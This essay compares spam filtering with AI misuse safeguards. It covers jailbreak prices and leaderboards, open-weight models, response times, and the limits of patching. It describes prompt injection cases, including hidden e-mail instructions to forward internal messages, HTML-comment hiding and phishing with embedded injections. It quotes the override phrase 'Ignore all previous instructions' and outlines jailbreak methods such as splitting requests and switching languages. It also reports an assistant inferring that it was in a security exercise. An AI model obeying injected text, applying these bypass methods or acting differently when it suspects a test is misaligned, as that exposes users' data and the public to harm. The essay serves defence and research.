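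The tax may remain higher for long, complicated work. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested memory. In an early experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. But the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 seemed to preserve its performance on public hacking tests, so the tax isn't always large for agents.

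### Who a high price deters

A fraudster will pay for a jailbreak only if it brings in more than it costs. As with the e-mail accounts in Goodman and Rounthwaite's analysis, the average cost per use is the price of the jailbreak multiplied by the chance that any one use leads the company to block it.

If the company notices one use in a thousand, a $278 jailbreak costs about 28 cents per use, and a $14,200 one costs $14.20. Somebody who earns a dollar from each use would buy only the first. A gang that expects a large ransom from a single victim could afford either. The company can also make the jailbreak less profitable by noticing it sooner.

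gentic.news describes a benchmark built around this idea, which looks for the point where an attack costs more than it could earn. An automated attacker spent $10.21 to defeat an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only $0.52 to $1.15 on each of five other cheap models. At those prices, even petty fraud could be worthwhile.

A person who wants to kill many people does not need to make a profit, so the price matters only if it is more than they can raise. Many people pay more than $14,200 for a car. Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In a Gray Swan contest, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, though some of the others may have barely tried. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the attacker, so a safeguard that takes hundreds of attempts to defeat may protect people even if each attempt costs a few cents.

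Organised groups can make up for their members' lack of skill by sharing what they learn. The Cognitive Revolution mentions a Cambridge study which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used AI models to develop explosives and that its cells had trained each other in jailbreaking. Once one member finds a jailbreak, the others can use it with almost no effort until the AI company blocks it.

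### Moving to the weakest model

An attacker who can't jailbreak one model can try another, so the cost that matters is the lowest among the models good enough for the job. FAR.AI estimated that a jailbreak for chemical weapons cost $102 on Grok 4.5, $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,200 on the other two models. If Google had made Gemini as secure as Claude, the attacker could still have paid $102 to jailbreak Grok. If only Grok had improved, the price would have risen to $307. Both would have had to improve before the attacker faced a price above $14,200.

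The strongest safeguards are still useful if the best-protected model is also the most capable, because an attacker who settles for another model gets worse help. The benefit of those safeguards therefore depends on the difference in ability between the two models, which varies by task.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't update a filter or close the user's account. The UK AI Security Institute explains that users can cheaply undo the model's refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, while the best-protected closed models take a determined expert weeks.

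FAR.AI used this weakness to build its leaderboard. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote many of the harmful requests and produced sample answers for the grader. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first ranking while it worked out a fair standard for them.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3. These estimates cover only cybersecurity, and the gap in biology or chemistry may differ.

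An attacker willing to wait about half a year can therefore get roughly the same help with hacking without defeating a company's safeguards. Some of that help is already valuable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, targeting flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A criminal who can get such an attack for about $1,000 has little reason to spend $14,200 looking for a jailbreak.

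The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still useful because they give society time to prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, as Project Glasswing's members do. Gleave is less hopeful about biology, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses.

Gleave also expects that if every US company adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Developers of open-weight models have to build in protection before release. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The institute sees early evidence that this method can work, but considers it unclear how precisely it can remove dangerous knowledge without also removing useful knowledge. Gleave thinks few companies have adopted it because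 they are reluctant to change the most expensive stage of training.

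## What the spam and AI cases share and where they differ

People who look to spam filtering for guidance on AI safeguards are relying on an argument from analogy:

1. Mail providers contained spam with layered defences that they constantly updated.
2. AI misuse resembles spam in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore AI companies can contain misuse with the same approach.

Specialists have disputed both premises.

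### Did mail providers contain spam?

Grooten (2015), in *The State of Spam in 2015*, concluded that spam was still a problem but that "we're dealing with it very well". He credited botnet takedowns, filters and blacklists that detect large campaigns, and authentication. He also suggested that criminals had found more harmful uses for their botnets than sending spam, which draws attention to the hijacked computers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from criminals moving to other crimes.

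Other accounts are gloomier. *The endless battle against spam* (Mueller, 2015) describes a constant battle between spammers and the people who run mail systems. The introduction to an excerpt from Brunton's history calls the scientists' side a "constantly losing battle".

The most specific pessimistic argument comes from Borenstein, in *Why Spam Might Be Good*, who was chief scientist at the e-mail company Mimecast. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that computing gets about twice as cheap every two years. Suppose spammers send *N* messages and a share *s* gets past the filters. If the defenders halve *s* in two years while the spammers double *N*, the number that gets through is

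2*N* × *s*/2 = *Ns*

which is exactly what it was before. Borenstein concluded that spam fighters were "forever running in place". He expected the easy techniques to run out before long, and hoped that economic remedies, such as refundable payments, would follow.

He was right that the work would never end, since Google was still tightening its rules for senders in 2025. But filters still keep most spam out of inboxes, even though the economic remedies did not arrive and sending e-mail is still free. Moore's law was probably the wrong measure of a spammer's costs, because cheaper computers don't make it much easier to earn a good reputation for a domain or find a bank that will accept payments for counterfeit drugs. Cheaper computing also lets defenders run checks that were too slow in 2006.

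Providers managed this even though many of their layers had gaps. Organisations often pay a cloud service to filter their mail before it goes to the company that hosts their mailboxes. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 673 .edu domains and 928 popular .com domains that used such services, and found that 80% let senders bypass the filter by delivering mail straight to the host. Most spammers have little reason to look for a gap at one particular university, but an attacker with a specific target has reason to look for one there.

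The first premise is therefore true if "contained" means that most people see little spam. Spammers never gave up, and filters were only part of the reason people see less of it.

### Time to bypass and time to respond

AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, an essay that introduces a security competition, supports the second premise. It describes the spam teams at companies such as Google, Facebook and Sophos as the first AI security engineers. One of these engineers, Pedram Keyani, helped found Facebook's site integrity team in 2007 and now works at OpenAI. His team judged itself by how quickly it could detect new attacks, respond to them and limit the damage.

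AI Village recommends tracking how long attackers need to find a reliable way past a defence (time to bypass) and how long the defender needs to notice the bypass and stop it (time to respond). A simple blocklist can be a first response while engineers retrain the model.

If attackers start searching again after each fix, the share of time during which they have a working bypass is

*R* / (*B* + *R*)

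where *B* is the time to bypass and *R* is the time to respond. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a bypass, and the company needs 10 days to notice it and 5 to fix it. The attackers then have a working bypass 15/45, or 33%, of the time. Halving the time needed for the fix lowers this to 29%, but halving the time needed to notice lowers it to 25%. This fits AI Village's observation that experienced teams spend most of their time on detection. (The real exposure would be greater, because many attackers search at once.)

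The table applies these ideas to the four spam cases and five AI cases.

| Case | Evasion | Response | Time to respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based spam filters | Disguised and innocent words | Retraining on labelled mail | Many months for Hotmail's first filter | Filters block most spam, but padding still fools some |
| Image spam | Text in pictures, then in PDF files | Signatures, character recognition | Two to three months for PDF spam | Image spam fell from 52% of spam to 7% in eight months |
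| Sender reputation | New domains, hijacked accounts | Blacklists, authentication, domain reputation | About an hour for blacklists, about 20 years to make authentication compulsory | Forgery is harder, but hijacked accounts pass |
| Charges and payments | Hijacked computers, new servers and bank accounts | Captchas, shutdowns, complaints to card networks | Not measured | Some sellers struggled to take cards, but spam recovered from the McColo shutdown |
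| AI classifiers | Split requests, disguised answers | Checking questions and answers together, then probes | About a year between published designs | One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Security work presented as maintenance | New classifier | Almost three weeks, with the model offline | Over 99% of the reported technique blocked, more false positives |
| Pictures in generative AI | Requests inside pictures, or no disguise at all on Grok | Filters that read pictures, limits on Grok | Eight days to Grok's first limit | Sexualised images still available in June |
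| Account bans | Resellers, stolen keys, false claims of permission | Bans, lawsuits, identity checks | Not published | Resellers replaced banned accounts |
| Cost of jailbreaks | Combinations of known tricks, weaker models | More work on safeguards | Before release, for attacks that testers reported | Expert time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but every system broke |

In all nine cases, attackers looked for something the current defence did not cover. This is weaker support for the analogy than it seems, because a defence that nobody tried to evade would not have left a record of such attempts. The response times also start from different events. Anthropic's three weeks are counted from a report by Amazon, and nobody knows whether other people had already found the technique by then.

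Time to bypass is easier to measure, because a company can hire people to attack its model. Anthropic had Trajectory Labs spend about 74 hours trying to make Claude Fable 5.1 write working exploits for known flaws. The testers sent over 6,500 requests but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1.

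Layered defences seem to slow down attackers of AI systems too. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that 98.2% of a contest's 217 active players completed the first task and 34.1% completed the last. HackerOne concludes that many simple filters are trivial to bypass, but that combined defences frustrate even skilled attackers. The drop also reflects harder tasks and players who lost interest, so it does not measure the effect of layering alone.

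### The argument against patching

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies cannot win by patching one jailbreak after another. A new jailbreak requires only a new prompt, and bloggers maintain lists of prompts that work. Building a defence takes much more effort, and it often fails against the next attack.

They compare this with memory errors, a kind of bug in programs written in languages such as C. These errors can let an attacker send data that the computer treats as instructions. After decades of patches, memory errors still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Programmers can avoid nearly all of them by using a language such as Rust, which does not allow them.

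Language models have a similar weakness because they receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Safety training also leaves gaps between the examples it covers. GPT-4o refused to answer a question about breaking into a car when it was asked in English or in Japanese, but answered when the user asked in Japanese and requested a reply in English.

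Williams-King and colleagues want companies to design models for security from the start, ideally with mathematical guarantees. They cite NASA, which spends about $30 million a year to keep a 400,000-line program to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about 4 bugs in total. Ordinary commercial code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000.

They predicted that attackers would keep winning until companies adopted such methods. The UK AI Security Institute has indeed broken every system it tested. But better classifiers and more testing have made the best-protected models much harder to break, even without a mathematical guarantee. The 22 months also partly reflect a slow response, since OpenAI eventually trained its models to give the developer's instructions priority.

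A guarantee needs an exact definition of what the system must not do. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody can define a harmful biology question in a way that excludes the same question from a vaccine researcher. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as human intentions are hard to formalise. Patching may ultimately fail for dual-use requests, but companies don't yet have a proven replacement.

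### Who reports the filter's mistakes

Mail recipients want their filter to work, so some will report the spam it misses. Goodman and Rounthwaite estimate one complaint per thousand spam messages, so a spammer who sends 10 million messages would cause about 10,000 complaints.

Graham explained in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that a learning filter needs users to delete spam with a different button from ordinary mail. He worried that the few people who buy from spammers were probably also the ones who wouldn't bother to use it. But a provider doesn't need reports from those people, because it can learn from reports by anyone else who received the same campaign.

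Usually, the only person who sees a jailbreak work is the user who wanted the answer. AI companies therefore depend on slower monitors, paid testers and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, all of which can miss a technique that its users keep to themselves.

Mail providers and AI companies also hear about opposite mistakes. Mail users see the spam that the filter misses, but many rarely open the junk folder, where they would find the legitimate mail it wrongly blocked. AI users see when the filter wrongly blocks their requests and complain, as they did when Fable 5 refused to explain protein, but they don't complain about harmful answers they asked for. If they listened only to complaints, mail providers would keep making their filters stricter and AI companies would keep loosening theirs.

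Attackers can also tell more easily whether they have succeeded against an AI model than against a spam filter. Coding Horror's *POPFile vs. POPFile* describes a demonstration by Graham-Cumming, who wrote the learning filter POPFile. He set an "evil" copy of the program that helped the spammer against a copy that protected the recipient. The evil copy won, but only when it received feedback on which messages got through. Spammers have to open test accounts to get this feedback, whereas a jailbreaker can see immediately whether the model answered.

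### When one failure is enough

A mail provider can undo some of its mistakes. Microsoft, for example, can remove a message from mailboxes after delivery, before many recipients have opened it. An AI company can close a user's account and fix its safeguards against later attempts, but it can't take back an answer that the user has read or copied.

The harm from most spam also adds up gradually. *Spam Is Dead* describes an inbox that received 15,000 spam messages a day, so a filter that caught 98% of them still let through 300. An average Gmail user, who would have received about 100, saw one or two. The filter was good enough for the Gmail user but left the owner of the larger inbox with a nuisance, though neither suffered much from any single message.

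Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of a million attempts, so that 1,000 succeed. If these are advertisements and one delivered message in 10,000 leads to a sale, the spammer can expect a tenth of a sale. If each recipient takes five seconds to delete the message, together they lose less than an hour and a half.

If the attempts are requests for help with a weapon, and one success in 10,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the chance of at least one attack is

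1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The filter performs equally well in both cases, but a 9.5% chance of a mass killing is unacceptable. To reduce it to about 0.1%, the filter would have to block 99.999% of the million attempts, letting through only 10.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and a million serious attempts to build weapons is far more than any company is likely to face. A fast response still has some value against an attacker who needs help for weeks, because the company has time to notice and cut off further help. If the attacker needs only one answer, even a fast response comes too late, and the defence depends entirely on how long it takes to bypass the safeguards.

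AI Village accepts this limit on its comparison. It recommends AI filters where traffic is heavy and the abuse is tolerable, and a more expensive solution where abuse would be catastrophic. When only a few people need access, a company can check who they are instead, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models. The company recently expanded its vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

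Much AI misuse is not catastrophic, though. Distillation, phishing messages and most malicious bulk requests are much more like spam, because their harm grows with their number and a filter that stops 99.9% of them removes most of it.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI model reads while working for somebody else. Anthropic's example is an e-mail with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks an AI assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant reads the instructions and may obey them. The attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes, as a spammer would.

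*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states the usual assumption that the developer's instructions and the user's own requests are trustworthy, while e-mails, web pages and files are not. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker.

| | Spam | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Outsider | Outsider | User |
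| Does the user want the filter? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can report a miss? | Any recipient | The user, if they notice | Usually nobody |
| How does the attacker test it? | With test accounts | With their own copy of the assistant | By reading the answers |
| Harm from one success | Usually small | Can include stolen data or money | Usually small, occasionally grave |

Criminals have begun to combine prompt injection with ordinary phishing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message analysed by the security company Barracuda. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation filters. A password-protected attachment targeted the human reader. If the reader ignored it, hidden instructions could make an AI assistant describe the message as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread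 the campaign was.

In 2003, spammers broke up words with HTML comments so that filters would miss the words but people could still read them. HTML comments are now a common place for attackers to hide text that they want an AI to read and a person to miss.

Defences have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.54% of attempts worked on Claude Opus 5 in a similar test, and that attackers given 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios.

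Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a web browser with two extra layers of protection. A probe checks what the model reads for hidden instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before the model carries them out. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without these layers, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attackers could still succeed in about 2% of real scenarios despite zero failures in the test. Anthropic warns that tests with a fixed list of attacks can give false confidence, so its attackers in these tests adapted to the model.

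Results also differ between tests. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attackers got past Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for the best competing model. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* used longer office tasks and found that attacks on the newer Fable 5.2 succeeded 10.0% of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%, and most often against Grok 4.5, at 91.4%.

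*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the best-known public trial, which invited strangers to e-mail an assistant based on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and the secret never leaked. But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so most attackers got no feedback. After about 500 messages, it also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise.

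Some defences stop injections only by discarding so much of the document that the model can no longer answer most questions. *MINE* (2026) tested its own defence and two rivals against an attacker who knew how the paper's defence worked. The rivals blocked most attacks, but the model answered only 6.2% and 9.8% of questions correctly on one set of documents. The paper's defence kept accuracy at 85% and let through about 5% of attacks, rising to 23% on longer documents.

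A defence outside the model can be more dependable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements against an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check can work well when developers can specify exactly what must not get out, such as a password, but dual-use questions lack such an exact definition.

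Barracuda also recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' bank details. This approval step can prevent a theft even if every filter misses the injection, because the attacker gains nothing until the assistant acts. A jailbreaker needs nothing more from the model once it has answered.
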